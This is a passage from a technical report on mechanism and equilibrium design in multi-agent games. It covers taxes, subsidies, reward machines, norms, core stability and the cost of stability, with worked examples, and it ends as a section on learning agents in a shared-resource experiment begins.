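| Only *r* | Met | 0 | 11 |
| Both | Met | 10 | 21 |
| Neither | Missed | 0 | 0 |

Agent 2 now chooses *q*, and both agents meet their goals. Nobody pays the tax, although agent 2 is 10 worse off than before.

No tax can make agent 2 choose the last row, because it would have to give up its goal. Wooldridge and colleagues compare the agent to a person whose goal is to stay alive and who would pay any tax to do so. *Characterising the Manipulability of Boolean Games* (Harrenstein, Turrini and Wooldridge, 2017) examines how far taxes that act only on costs can remove equilibria or introduce new ones.

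The designer has to know the agents' goals to choose such a tax. Adiga, Kraus and Ravi (2020), in *Boolean Games*, instead use taxes as queries to infer those goals.

Wooldridge and colleagues ask whether a tax can make the objective hold in some equilibrium or in every equilibrium. These are the E-Nash and A-Nash questions, but their version of A-Nash also requires at least one equilibrium to exist, as does the later work on equilibrium design.

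### Subsidies with a budget

Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2019), in *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games*, apply the idea to infinite games between agents with mean payoffs. Each agent receives a whole-number payoff in every state the system visits. The designer publishes a subsidy scheme, which lists an extra payment for each agent in each state. The listed amounts may not add up to more than a budget β. The designer's objective is a temporal logic formula, which the agents don't care about.

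Without the budget limit, E-Nash would be easy. The designer could add subsidies until each agent earned the same in every state. No agent could then gain by deviating, so every run would be an equilibrium, including any that met the objective.

With a budget of β, the number of possible schemes is finite but grows quickly. If *m* is the number of agents times the number of states, there are (β + *m*)!/(β! *m*!) schemes. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has two agents and five states, so *m* is 10. A budget of 10 then allows 184,756 schemes.

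To test a scheme, the algorithm calculates each agent's punishment value in each state, which is the highest payoff the agent can secure there if all the others try to minimize it. A run can result from a Nash equilibrium if no agent can deviate from it to a state where its punishment value is higher than its payoff on the run. The algorithm deletes the moves that would allow such deviations and searches the remaining moves for a suitable run.

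How much computation the search takes depends on the form of the objective. Many practical objectives fit a restricted form called GR(1), which requires that if certain things happen infinitely often, certain other things do too. For example, an objective might require that if requests keep arriving, answers keep arriving.

| Question | Any temporal formula | GR(1) formula |
|---|---|---|
| Can a subsidy within the budget achieve the objective in some equilibrium? | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
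| Can it achieve the objective in every equilibrium? | PSPACE-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP. The designer must find a subsidy and then check that no equilibrium under it violates the objective. The designer can find the smallest sufficient budget by repeating either test in a binary search, which takes only polynomially many tests because that budget has a known upper limit.

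These problems are much easier than Perelli's problems for norms that can disable only certain commands, mainly because Perelli's agents have temporal logic goals. Agents with mean payoffs are simpler to analyse, partly because the others can punish a deviator without remembering the past. The comparison therefore doesn't show that subsidies are easier to design than norms.

### Two robots that keep meeting

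In *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints*, Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2024) work through a subsidy for two robots on a grid with three columns and two rows. Robot A travels back and forth between the corners (0,0) and (2,1), and robot B between (2,0) and (0,1). At each step, both robots must move one cell in any direction, including diagonally. Each move uses 1 unit of energy, and reaching the next corner earns 3.

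The shortest trip takes two moves, through either (1,0) or (1,1). A robot gets −1 for the first move and 3 − 1 = 2 for the second, an average of ½. Both routes are equally good, so A always using (1,0) and B always using (1,1) is an equilibrium. Both robots using (1,1) at the same time on every trip is also an equilibrium, which the designer wants to rule out.

The subsidy pays A an extra 1 whenever it arrives at a corner through (1,0), and B an extra 1 whenever it arrives through (1,1):

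| Route | A's average before | A's average after | B's average before | B's average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through (1,0) | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Through (1,1) | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 |

In every equilibrium, each robot uses only its own subsidised route. The two routes share no cells, so the robots cannot meet, whatever their timing.

The robots may still meet a few times before they settle down. A finite number of detours does not affect a long-run average, so a robot loses nothing by making them. The subsidy therefore guarantees that the robots meet only finitely often, and it would fail if the designer required that they never meet.

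The budget is also a poor guide to what the designer will spend. It counts each entry on the list once, but the robots collect the payments on every trip. Each robot's average rises by ½, so the designer pays an average of 1 per round forever.

### Who benefits from the subsidy

The 2019 model does not account for how well off the agents are. The 2024 version adds utilitarian social welfare (the sum of the agents' payoffs) and egalitarian social welfare (the payoff of the worst-off agent). The designer can require that even the worst equilibrium reaches a threshold on one of these measures.

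To see the difference, suppose robot B uses 2 units of energy per move instead of 1. Without a subsidy, B's average is then −½, while A's is still ½. B will drain its battery and stop moving, even though the sum of the averages is 0, which looks sustainable. This outcome fails an egalitarian threshold of 0. The subsidy described above happens to solve the problem, because it raises B's average to 0 and A's to 1.

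Gutierrez and colleagues report that adding a threshold leaves all four complexity results unchanged. However, their published procedures check whether some equilibrium reaches the threshold, while their definition requires the worst equilibrium to reach it. A designer who needs every equilibrium to reach the threshold would need to test the worst one separately.

### Why a tax may need a memory

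A fixed subsidy could not stop the robots from meeting a few times at the start. Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge (2023), in *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games*, prove that fixed taxes have the same weakness and that history-dependent taxes can overcome it. Their agents prioritise satisfying a temporal logic goal over reducing their average cost. A fixed tax always charges the same amount for the same actions in the same state. A history-dependent tax is a finite-state machine that can change its charges according to what has happened, much as a dynamic norm changes what it forbids.

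Their example has two agents and four states, *s*₀ to *s*₃. Both agents want to visit *s*₁ or *s*₂ infinitely often. The designer wants them never to enter *s*₂ or *s*₃. The ideal run alternates between *s*₀ and *s*₁ forever, which satisfies both agents and the designer.

Both agents still meet their goals in a run that passes through *s*₂ once and then alternates between *s*₀ and *s*₁. A fixed tax on entering *s*₂, however high, doesn't change their average cost, because they pay it only once. Neither agent gains by avoiding *s*₂, so the bad equilibrium remains.

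The history-dependent tax starts at zero. If the agents ever enter *s*₂ or *s*₃, it switches permanently to a charge on every action. This charge is larger than any cost an agent could otherwise incur, so even one visit raises the average cost. If a strategy profile leads to such a visit, some agent can deviate to avoid both states, meet its goal and lower its cost. Only runs that satisfy the designer remain as equilibria, and the agents pay no tax on those runs.

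This advantage concerns A-Nash only. For E-Nash, a fixed tax works as well as any other. The designer uses it to make all actions cost the same, so that only goals matter. Hyland and colleagues show that no tax can create an equilibrium that this cost-free game lacks, so taxation cannot help if none of the cost-free equilibria meets the objective.

They also describe which equilibria a history-dependent tax can remove. Some agent must be able to bring about a different run without losing a goal it currently meets. The tax can then make that run cheaper. If the tax is to remove several equilibria, the price differences this requires must also be consistent, since no tax can make an agent prefer run X to run Y and also run Y to run X.

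Taxes are therefore most powerful when agents' goals are easy to satisfy. In another of their examples, two robots in an orchard only want to avoid crashing. They choose almost all their other actions by cost, so the designer can use taxes to get them to pick apples and deliver them to a basket.

Finding a tax for A-Nash needs at least doubly exponential time in the worst case, and Hyland and colleagues conjecture that it needs more.

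### Rewards with a memory

*Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design* (Najib and Perelli, 2024) lets subsidies depend on the history of play as well. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that tracks the run and sets each agent's reward in each round. The agents and the designer have mean payoffs, and the rewards are deducted from the designer's. The budget limits what the designer can pay in any one round.

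In one example, a robot is meant to carry goods from location *t* to location *m*. It can go through a corridor on the left, *l*, or one on the right, *r*, which is under maintenance. From *m* it returns directly to *t*. The designer earns 2 whenever the robot is at *m* and 1 whenever it is at *l*. The robot earns nothing anywhere, so it has no reason to prefer one run to another. In the worst equilibrium, it goes back and forth between *t* and *r* forever, and the designer gets 0.

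Suppose the designer can pay at most 1 per round. It could try several fixed subsidies:

- **Pay 1 at *m*.** The robot makes deliveries but may use either corridor. If it always goes through *r*, the designer averages (0 + 0 + 2 − 1)/3 = ⅓.
- **Pay 1 at *l*.** The robot earns most by shuttling between *t* and *l*, and never delivers anything.
- **Pay 1 at *l* and 1 at *m*.** The robot delivers through *l*, but the designer pays twice for each delivery and averages (0 + 0 + 1)/3 = ⅓.

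A reward machine can be set to pay 1 at *m* only when the robot has just come from *l*. The robot then always delivers through *l*, and the designer pays once per delivery, which gives the designer (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = ⅔ even in the worst equilibrium. A fixed subsidy can't do this, because the state *m* is the same whichever corridor the robot used.

The designer can do better still by paying only for every second delivery. The robot has no other way to earn anything, so it continues as before, and the designer's average rises to (3 + 3 − 1)/6 = ⅚. If the designer pays for every *k*th delivery, its average is 1 − 1/(3*k*). This average approaches 1 as *k* increases but never reaches it, so there is no best reward machine, just as there was sometimes no dynamic norm with the lowest average cost. Najib and Perelli therefore calculate the best and worst equilibrium values to within a chosen margin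 ε.

The example relies on a very patient robot, which considers only its long-run average payoff and so will make 1,000 deliveries for a single payment of 1. A robot that valued early payments more, or doubted that the designer would still be there to pay it, might stop sooner.

Najib and Perelli find a reward machine the same way Perelli found norms, by treating it as an extra player, but this player's moves are payments instead of bans. Deciding whether a machine can improve the designer's payoff by a given amount takes polynomial time with access to a solver for NP problems. This holds for both the best and the worst equilibrium.

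### A threat that no tax can break

The file-sharing network allows a direct comparison between norms and taxes. The argument below is this report's own derivation from the definitions of Perelli and of Hyland and colleagues, not a published result, so readers should check it before relying on it.

Each agent wants to receive the other's documents infinitely often, and the designer wants the two downloads never to happen at once. Suppose the agents put these goals first and their costs second, and follow this plan:

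1. Both upload in round 1.
2. From round 2 on, they alternate. Agent 1 uploads in even rounds and agent 2 in odd rounds.
3. If either of them ever departs from the plan, the other stops uploading for ever.

Both agents meet their goals, but the uploads in round 1 lead to a simultaneous download, so the objective fails. Taxing the joint upload gives neither agent a reason to deviate. If agent 1 skips its upload in round 1, agent 2 never uploads again, so agent 1 receives at most one document and misses its goal, which no saving can make up for. The same is true of agent 2, and of a deviation in any later round. The plan is therefore a Nash equilibrium under every finite tax, whether fixed or history-dependent. A subsidy for skipping the upload fails for the same reason.

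This agrees with Hyland and colleagues' condition for removing an equilibrium, because neither agent can bring about a different run and still achieve its goal. No tax removes this bad equilibrium, so A-Nash has no solution by taxation on this network.

Perelli's alternating norm removes the plan by blocking agent 1's upload in round 1. The simultaneous download then cannot happen, even if the agents still prefer it.

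A tax does remove some bad equilibria. The table compares the norm with a fixed tax on each agent for every simultaneous upload:

| Strategy profile | Under the tax | Under the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Both always upload, whatever the other does | No longer an equilibrium | Impossible |
| Both upload once together, then alternate under threat | Still an equilibrium | Impossible |
| Both alternate from the start under threat | Still an equilibrium | Still an equilibrium |

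In the first row, an agent can avoid the tax without risking its goal, because it still receives everything if it stops uploading. In the second row, the threat removes this option. Whether a tax works therefore depends on how the agents would respond to one another, which a designer can't observe while everyone follows the plan.

The argument uses Nash equilibrium, which doesn't require that an agent would carry out its threat. Suppose that both agents have stopped uploading after a departure from the plan, and the designer taxes every round in which an agent fails to upload. Agent 1 can no longer reach its goal by itself, so only cost matters to it, and it would do better to resume uploading. This plan would therefore fail under subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires threats to be worth carrying out. The example doesn't settle whether a tax could remove every bad subgame-perfect equilibrium.

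### When nobody can block the action

A designer may be unable to enforce a norm. As an example of a charge, Najib and Perelli give London's Ultra Low Emission Zone, where drivers of more polluting vehicles can decide whether to pay and enter.

The same network can illustrate this (again as an original derivation). Suppose the agents run their own software, so the server's operator cannot disable uploads but can charge for using the server. Each agent now cares about its mean payoff and earns 1 in each round when it downloads a document. Uploading is still free. If both always upload, each averages 1, and if they alternate, each averages ½. Both agents now prefer simultaneous downloads, and no norm is available to prevent them.

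A fixed tax of *c* on each agent for every simultaneous download reduces the number of such downloads but can't eliminate them. The agents can still threaten to stop uploading for ever, which would leave a deviator with an average of 0. They can therefore sustain any plan that gives both of them at least 0. If a share α of rounds has simultaneous downloads and they alternate in the rest, each averages α(1 − *c*) + (1 − α)/2. This is at least 0 as long as α is no more than 1/(2*c* − 1):

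| Tax per simultaneous download | Largest share of rounds with simultaneous downloads |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 10 | 5.3% |
| 100 | 0.5% |

A history-dependent tax eliminates them completely. The operator charges nothing until the first simultaneous download, and from then on charges each agent 2 in every round. Any run with a simultaneous download then gives each agent at most 1 − 2 = −1. Any agent can guarantee itself 0 by never uploading, which makes a simultaneous download impossible. So no run with such a download is an equilibrium, whatever the agents threaten. Alternating under threat is still an equilibrium and gives each agent ½. The tax therefore solves A-Nash without blocking any actions.

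The goal-first agents resisted this kind of tax because the threat put their goal at risk, and no amount of money could compensate them for losing it. Agents with mean payoffs can lose at most 1 per round if the threat is carried out, so a permanent charge of more than 1 outweighs it.

An operator that can't charge the agents either, like Monderer and Tennenholtz's designer, can use a subsidy. It pays each agent 2 per round until the first simultaneous download, then stops permanently. An agent that never uploads is then sure of at least 2, while a run with a simultaneous download gives it an average of at most 1. The subsidy creates the same incentive as the tax, but in equilibrium the operator never collects the tax, while it pays 4 in subsidies every round.

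## Three agents and an empty core: stability against groups

The taxes and subsidies in the last case deter each agent from deviating alone, but a rule that does this can still fail when two agents deviate together. If agents can make binding agreements, the designer therefore has to consider the core, which is the set of outcomes from which no group can deviate in a way that is sure to benefit all its members, whatever the outsiders do.

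### Agents with goals always have a stable outcome

Gutierrez and colleagues prove that the core is never empty under goal preferences by giving a procedure that finds a profile in it. The procedure starts from any strategy profile. If some agents are missing their goals but could jointly guarantee them, they switch to strategies that do so. They now meet their goals whatever anyone else does, so they have no reason to move again. Each switch leaves fewer agents without their goals, so with *n* agents the procedure stops after at most *n* switches, and the profile it reaches is in the core.

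A core profile can leave some members of a group unsatisfied even when the group could guarantee all its members' goals. Suppose agent 1 chooses once between "up" and "down". Agent 2 wants "up", agent 3 wants "down", and agent 1's goal is satisfied either way. Agents 1 and 3 could guarantee both their goals by agreeing on "down". But "up" is in the core too, because agent 1 would gain nothing by switching and agent 3 cannot change the result alone. In general, if a group can guarantee all its members' goals, every core profile satisfies at least one member, and some core profile satisfies all of them.

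The result depends on how cautious a deviating group has to be. The strong core is a variant that counts only credible replies, meaning that outsiders may punish a group only if every agent that was meeting its goal still meets it afterwards. Fewer threats count, so more deviations succeed. The strong core is still non-empty with two or three agents, but with four it can be empty. An automated search through small games found a counterexample with six final states, each satisfying a different pair of the four agents.

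### Three pairs that undo each other's agreements

With mean payoffs the procedure can go on for ever, because an agent that has just gained from one group may gain more by joining another. This cannot happen with two agents, but it can with three. In the example that Gutierrez and colleagues give, each of three agents plays *H* or *T* at the start, and their choices determine the next state:

| Choices at the start | Next state | Payoffs per round to agents 1, 2 and 3 |
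|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 both play *H* | R | 2, 1, 0 |
| Agent 2 plays *T* and agent 3 plays *H* | B | 0, 2, 1 |
| Agents 1 and 3 both play *T* | Y | 1, 0, 2 |
| Anything else | Start | −1, −1, −1 |

Once the agents reach R, B or Y, they stay there forever. The three states could be technical standards for three companies to choose from. Each standard suits one company well, another tolerably and the third not at all, and any two companies can together decide which standard is adopted.

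No outcome is stable against groups. If the agents plan to go to R, agents 2 and 3 can go to B instead, which raises their payoffs from 1 and 0 to 2 and 1. If they plan to go to B, agents 1 and 3 can go to Y and raise theirs from 0 and 1 to 1 and 2. If they plan to go to Y, agents 1 and 2 can go to R and raise theirs from 1 and 0 to 2 and 1, which completes the cycle. Staying at the start is worse for everyone. The remaining agent cannot prevent any of these deviations, so the core is empty even under its cautious definition, which counts a deviation only if it succeeds whatever the outsiders do. A definition that ignored some of their replies would only add deviations.

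The game does have a Nash equilibrium, in which agents 1 and 2 always play *H* and agent 3 always plays *T*, leading to R. If agent 2 alone switches to *T*, the system stays at the start and agent 2 gets −1 instead of 1. Agent 3 gets 0 whatever it does, and agent 1 already has its best payoff. A designer who tested only for Nash equilibrium would accept this profile, but agents 2 and 3 could then overturn it by agreement.

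### What a non-empty core requires

In their paper on mean payoffs, Gutierrez and colleagues give a condition that determines whether the core of any such game is empty. The combinations of payoffs that a group can guarantee its members form a region made of finitely many pieces with flat sides, where each side is a limit such as "agent 2 gets at most 2". An outcome resists the group if, for every piece, its payoffs reach or pass at least one side. The core is non-empty exactly when the agents can together achieve an outcome that resists every group.

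Agents 2 and 3, for example, can guarantee themselves at most 2 and 1. An outcome resists them if agent 2 already gets at least 2 or agent 3 at least 1, since one of them then has nothing to gain. Single agents can't guarantee themselves anything useful here, so only the pairs matter:

| Outcome | Resists agents 1 and 2? | Resists agents 2 and 3? | Resists agents 1 and 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | Yes | No | Yes |
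| 0, 2, 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1, 0, 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row would be stable, but no run of the original game produces it.

Deciding whether the core is empty is harder than deciding whether a Nash equilibrium exists. The table compares the two for agents with mean payoffs:

| Question | Nash equilibrium | Core |
|---|---|---|
| Does a stable profile exist? | NP-complete | Σ₃ᵖ-complete |
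| Does some stable profile satisfy a GR(1) formula? | NP-complete | Σ₃ᵖ-complete |
| Do all stable profiles satisfy a GR(1) formula? | co-NP-complete | Π₃ᵖ-complete |
| Does some or every stable profile satisfy an arbitrary temporal formula? | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

Σ₃ᵖ is two levels above NP, and Π₃ᵖ is the corresponding class for "every" questions. The extra levels come from the definition of the core, which requires that for every group and every plan the group might adopt, the outsiders have a reply that leaves some member of the group no better off. The best reply depends on the plan, and it may hurt a different member each time. For Nash equilibrium there is only one deviator to punish, and one fixed punishment is enough. With an arbitrary temporal formula, this difference in complexity disappears because checking the formula is already the hardest step.

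Checking whether a given profile is in the core is PSPACE-complete, so, as far as anyone knows, it is harder than deciding whether the core has any members. It is harder because a profile with a short description can produce a very long run. Thirty agents with one bit of memory each can act as a counter that takes more than a billion rounds to repeat, and a checker has to follow the whole cycle to calculate the payoffs. Showing that the core is non-empty only requires finding suitable payoffs, and Gutierrez and colleagues prove that whenever such payoffs exist, some are short enough to write down.

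### Filling the core with payments

Gutierrez and colleagues repair the example by changing the payoffs at the start to 1 for each agent. Staying there is then stable because, although each pair could move to a state that gives one member 2, the other would still get 1 (see the last row of the first table in the previous part). No other outcome is stable, since the change doesn't affect the cycle among R, B and Y. If agent 1 plays *H* and the others play *T* in every round, staying is also a Nash equilibrium, so the agents don't need a binding agreement to keep to it.

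This repair is expensive. The start originally costs each agent 1, so the designer has to add 2 per agent, or 6 in every round. The cheaper payments and the norms that follow are original derivations from the table of moves, not published results. Paying agent 3 an extra 1 in R would be enough. The payoffs there become 2, 1 and 1, and agent 3 no longer gains by going to B with agent 2. Agents 1 and 3 have no reason to go to Y together, because agent 1 would drop from 2 to 1.

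A tax can make an outcome stable without any expense. If the designer taxes agent 3 by 1 in B, the payoffs there become 0, 2 and 0. Agent 3 then gains nothing by leaving R for B, so the outcome 2, 1, 0 is stable and nobody pays the tax, but agent 3 is left with 0. All these amounts make one partner exactly indifferent, so a careful designer would use slightly larger ones.

Payments can also remove a bad outcome from the core. In another two-agent game from the same paper, each agent chooses left or right, and agent 1 earns the same whatever happens. Agent 2 earns more if both choose right than if both choose left, but it loses by choosing right alone. Both choosing left is in the core because a group deviates only if every member gains, and agent 1 would gain nothing by switching. If the designer pays agent 1 even a small amount when both choose right, both gain by switching, so both choosing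 left is no longer in the core.

### Closing one way out

Gutierrez and colleagues mention norms as another way to repair an empty core but leave them to future work. In the example, R is unstable only because agents 2 and 3 can go to B. A norm that forbids agent 2 to play *T* at the start prevents this. The system then goes to R if agent 1 plays *H*, whatever the others do. If agent 1 plays *T*, agent 3 chooses between going to Y and staying at the start. The outcome 2, 1, 0 is therefore stable. It is the only stable outcome because, under any plan to go to Y or stay at the start, agent 1 can play *H* instead and take the system to R by itself.

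| Repair | Only stable payoffs | Designer's expense per round |
|---|---|---|
| Raise every payoff at the start from −1 to 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 6 |
| Pay agent 3 an extra 1 in R | 2, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Tax agent 3 by 1 in B | 2, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Forbid agent 2 to play *T* at the start | 2, 1, 0 | 0 |

The norm produces the same result as the tax, and agent 3 gets nothing. Closing the route to Y instead would select B, and closing the route to R would select Y, so the designer decides who gets 2 and who gets 0. A designer with no favourite could draw lots among the three norms. Each agent's expected payoff before the draw would then be 1, as under the first repair, without payments.

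As with Nash equilibrium, a norm that leaves only one strategy profile always makes the core non-empty, because no group has another strategy to switch to. For example, a norm could force agent 1 to play *H* and the others to play *T* in every round. The agents would then stay at the start and lose 1 per round for ever, and this outcome would count as stable.

Milder norms can backfire, because a group's deviation has to succeed against every reply by the outsiders, and a norm that binds the outsiders removes some of those replies. Suppose the designer has already raised the payoffs at the start to 1 each and then adds the norm against agent 2's *T*. Before the norm, agent 1 needed agent 2's agreement to reach R. With the norm, agent 1 can reach R alone and get 2 instead of 1. The outcome 2, 1, 0 then replaces 1, 1, 1 in the core, which leaves agent 3 worse off than if the designer had only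 raised the payoffs. Capping only one agent's sending rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma backfires in the same way.

### Norms on combinations of actions

The norm on agent 2 forbids more than the designer needs, because only the combination of agent 2's *T* with agent 3's *H* leads to B. *A Framework for Coalitional Normative Systems* (Wu, Wang and Xie, 2011) studies norms that forbid such combinations but leave each action legal in itself. In its example, two agents have two actions each, and the four combinations lead to four different states. A coalitional norm can exclude just one of these states, but an ordinary norm can't, because forbidding either agent's action removes two combinations.

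If the start pays 1 to each agent, the choice of norm for closing the route to B makes a real difference:

| Norm at the start | What agent 1 can now force alone | Stable payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 may not play *T* | R | 2, 1, 0 |
| Agent 3 may not play *H* | Y | 2, 1, 0 and 1, 1, 1 |
| Agents 2 and 3 may not combine *T* and *H* | Nothing | 2, 1, 0 and 1, 1, 1 |

The norm on agent 3 also gives agent 1 a new power, but this power is harmless because agent 1 gets only 1 in Y. The norm on the combination gives no single agent control over the outcome.

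Wu and colleagues prove two general limits that help a designer anticipate such effects. Suppose a norm binds the members of a group *C*.

- A group that contains all of *C* gains no new powers, because its members could already have chosen to avoid the forbidden combinations.
- A group that contains nobody from *C* loses no powers, because its own actions are unaffected and the others have fewer ways to respond.

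Wu and colleagues state these limits for temporal objectives, but the argument concerns the sets of possible runs, so it applies to payoffs too. A norm therefore has to bind at least one of agents 2 and 3 to stop them from going to B. The designer then only needs to check for new deviations by groups that leave out at least one agent the norm binds. If the norm binds agent 2, those groups are agent 1, agent 3 and the two together, and agent 1 turns out to have a new deviation. Wu and colleagues also show that there are no other limits of this kind, because any other power can appear or disappear in some system.

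An agent cannot tell from its own action alone whether it is about to break a coalitional norm, so the agents it binds have to consult each other before they move. Wu and colleagues therefore prefer norms that bind as few agents as possible. Finding a coalitional norm is no harder, in complexity terms, than finding an ordinary one. Checking a given norm takes polynomial time, and deciding whether a suitable norm exists is NP-complete, even with one agent.

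Their objectives concern what groups can bring about, not whether an outcome is in the core. But when agents have goals, the core can be expressed in the logic ATL\*. The formula is true when some run satisfies the designer's objective and the goals of certain agents, and no group of the remaining agents can guarantee all its members' goals. The method of Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues finds dynamic norms for ATL\* objectives, so in principle it can also find a norm under which some core outcome satisfies the designer's objective.

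*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* points out that this encoding does not carry over directly to mean payoffs, because whether a group improves depends on the payoffs of the profile it would be leaving. The logic can compare a group's possible payoffs only with fixed amounts. A designer could use it to test whether the outcome 1, 1, 1 is stable under a proposed norm, but could not use this encoding to search for a stable outcome whose payoffs are unknown.

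### When agents can share their payoffs

So far every agent has kept the payoff from its state. Classical cooperative game theory often assumes instead that the members of a group can divide their earnings as they like. The total a group can secure is then enough to describe it. An outcome is a division of what all the agents earn together, and it is in the core if every group receives at least what it could secure alone.

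The core of such a game can also be empty. Suppose three agents vote on how to divide 1, and any two of them form a majority. Any pair can take the whole 1, but every division leaves some pair with less than that. An equal division, for example, gives each pair 2/3. Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009), in *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*, consider an outside party that offers to add money only if all the agents stay together. The cost of stability is the smallest offer that makes the core non-empty.

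For the three voters, call the agents' shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃. Each pair must receive at least 1:

*p*₁ + *p*₂ ≥ 1, *p*₂ + *p*₃ ≥ 1, *p*₁ + *p*₃ ≥ 1.

Adding these gives 2(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃) ≥ 3, so the shares must add up to at least 1.5. The agents have 1, so the cost of stability is 0.5, and with that subsidy each of them gets 0.5. If there are *n* equal voters and *k* of them are enough to win, the cost is *n*/*k* − 1:

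| Voters | Needed to win | Cost of stability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 51 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |

The cost in the last row is zero because every voter has a veto. In a game where each group either wins or loses, the core is non-empty exactly when some agent has a veto, meaning that it belongs to every winning group. The agents with a veto then share everything. Bachrach and colleagues consider games in which two separate groups never lose by merging, so it is efficient for everyone to stay together. With *n* agents, the cost of stability in these games can approach √*n* − 1 times what the agents earn, or about nine times for 100 agents.

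If its agents can share, the game with R, B and Y becomes the three-voter game with all amounts tripled. Each pair can secure 3 in total by going to the state it controls, and all three together also earn 3. The cost of stability is therefore 1.5 per round. Without sharing, a payment of 1 to agent 3 in R was enough. With sharing, the designer has to spend more, because agents 2 and 3 would have 2 between them in R but could earn 3 in B, so agent 2 could compensate agent 3 for going there. The original repair, which gives each agent 1 at the start, also fails because agents 1 and 2 can go to R and split its 3 equally.

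A fine is again cheaper than a subsidy if the designer can impose one. Suppose any pair of the three voters that breaks away has to pay 1/3. The pair would keep 2/3, which it already gets under an equal division, so the equal division is stable and nobody pays the fine. This is the idea behind the ε-core, a weaker form of stability that Bachrach and colleagues mention as an alternative to external payments.

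### Limiting which groups can form

A designer can also restrict who may make agreements with whom, without changing the actions or the payoffs. Competition law does this by forbidding rival companies to fix prices together. In the standard model, which goes back to Roger Myerson and is used in *Coalition Games on Interaction Graphs* (2015), the agents are points on a graph, and a group can form only if links within the group connect all its members.

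Suppose agents 1 and 3 in the game with R, B and Y have no link, so they can cooperate only if agent 2 joins them. Outcome B, with payoffs 0, 2, 1, is then stable, because agents 1 and 3 were the only pair with a reason to leave it. Agent 2 belongs to both of the remaining pairs and gets the best payoff. In the three-voter game with the same links, agent 2 can veto every majority, so the core is no longer empty, but its only outcome gives agent 2 everything.

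The number of links matters less than their pattern. With five voters, three of whom can win, the cost of stability depends on the graph as follows (the formula above gives the first row, and the same kind of addition gives the others):

| Links | Connected groups of three | Cost of stability |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair (10 links) | 10 | 2/3 |
| A ring (5 links) | 5 | 2/3 |
| A line (4 links) | 3 | 0 |

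Cutting the links from ten to five still leaves the core empty. Each voter on the ring belongs to three of the five winning groups, so the five conditions together require the shares to total at least 5/3, more than the 1 available. Cutting one more link turns the ring into a line, where the middle voter belongs to every winning group and so has a veto.

The line is an example of a tree, a connected graph without loops. Gabrielle Demange showed that trees in general leave a stable outcome, provided that separate groups never lose by merging. For other graphs, researchers use treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree. *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions* (2014) reports that Meir and colleagues used treewidth in 2013 to study the structure of cooperative games. The 2014 paper uses it for computation in games where agents divide their resources among several groups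 at once. In these games, when no task involves more than two agents and the links form a tree, most questions about stability can be answered in time polynomial in the number of agents and the size of the largest resource.

### Transfers among the agents themselves

Agents that stand to gain from an outcome can sometimes pay for it themselves, without an outside subsidy. Kavner (2026), in *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers*, studies agents that first sign contracts and then vote. A contract promises a payment from one agent to another if a particular plan wins. The main results concern a consensus rule, under which a plan wins only if every agent ranks it first. Otherwise, a default takes effect.

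In Kavner's example, five agents choose between a default and a new plan:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| New plan | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 17 |
| New plan with transfers | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 17 |

Without contracts the default wins, although the new plan is worth 4 more in total. Agent 5 therefore promises 2 to agent 1 and 1 each to agents 3 and 4 if the new plan wins. Nobody is worse off under the new plan, all five vote for it, and agent 5 gains 4 after paying them.

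The result is a strong Nash equilibrium, meaning that no group can change its votes and payments so that some members gain and none lose, if everyone else then votes honestly on the new payoffs. Kavner proves that such an equilibrium always exists under the consensus rule and always maximises the agents' total payoff. An algorithm finds suitable payments in time proportional to the number of agents times the number of plans.

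The consensus rule matters because it gives every agent a veto. For other voting rules, Kavner shows only that a stable outcome has to maximise the total, and provides a quick test that rules out many deviations. The game with R, B and Y shows why transfers alone are not enough when smaller groups can decide. Agent 1 could go to R and pay 1 to agent 3, leaving each of the three with 1, but agents 1 and 2 would both do better by leaving out agent 3 and taking 1.5 each. However the three agents divide the total of 3, some pair can do better.

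Suppose the designer changes the rules so that the system leaves the start only if all three agents agree on the next state. A pair can no longer guarantee its members more than −1 each, so going to R and dividing the payoff of 3 equally is in the core, at no expense to the designer. This combines a restriction with a payment, since the agreement is protected by a veto and made fair by a transfer.

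The veto doesn't guarantee that the agents choose the equal division, because many unequal ones are also in the core, including 2, 1, 0 with no transfer. Kavner raises a related problem, using an example in which two agents both get 0 by default. One plan would give them 1 and 1,000, and another would give them 2 and 100. Under the model's assumptions, the first agent would accept either plan, but in practice it might refuse 1 and hold out for 2, even though that gives up most of the total gain.

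## Learning agents and language-model agents: stated rules and enforced rules

The results so far follow from assumptions about what agents want and how they choose. Researchers can also put agents into a game, change its rules and record what happens. The agents in the experiments below are either reinforcement learners, which repeat whatever has earned them rewards, or language models, which read a description of the game and write their moves. The researchers don't calculate an equilibrium for these agents, and the agents may never reach one.

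### A regulator that learns

Cheang, José and Sichman (2025), in *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*, let five reinforcement learners share a renewable resource, such as a fishery. The learners take turns consuming up to 1,500 units each. After every five turns, a stock of *R* units grows by 0.3*R*(1 − *R*/50,000). Growth peaks at 3,750 units, when the stock is 25,000, so the learners can each take 750 units per turn indefinitely. If they all take 1,500, the stock soon runs out.

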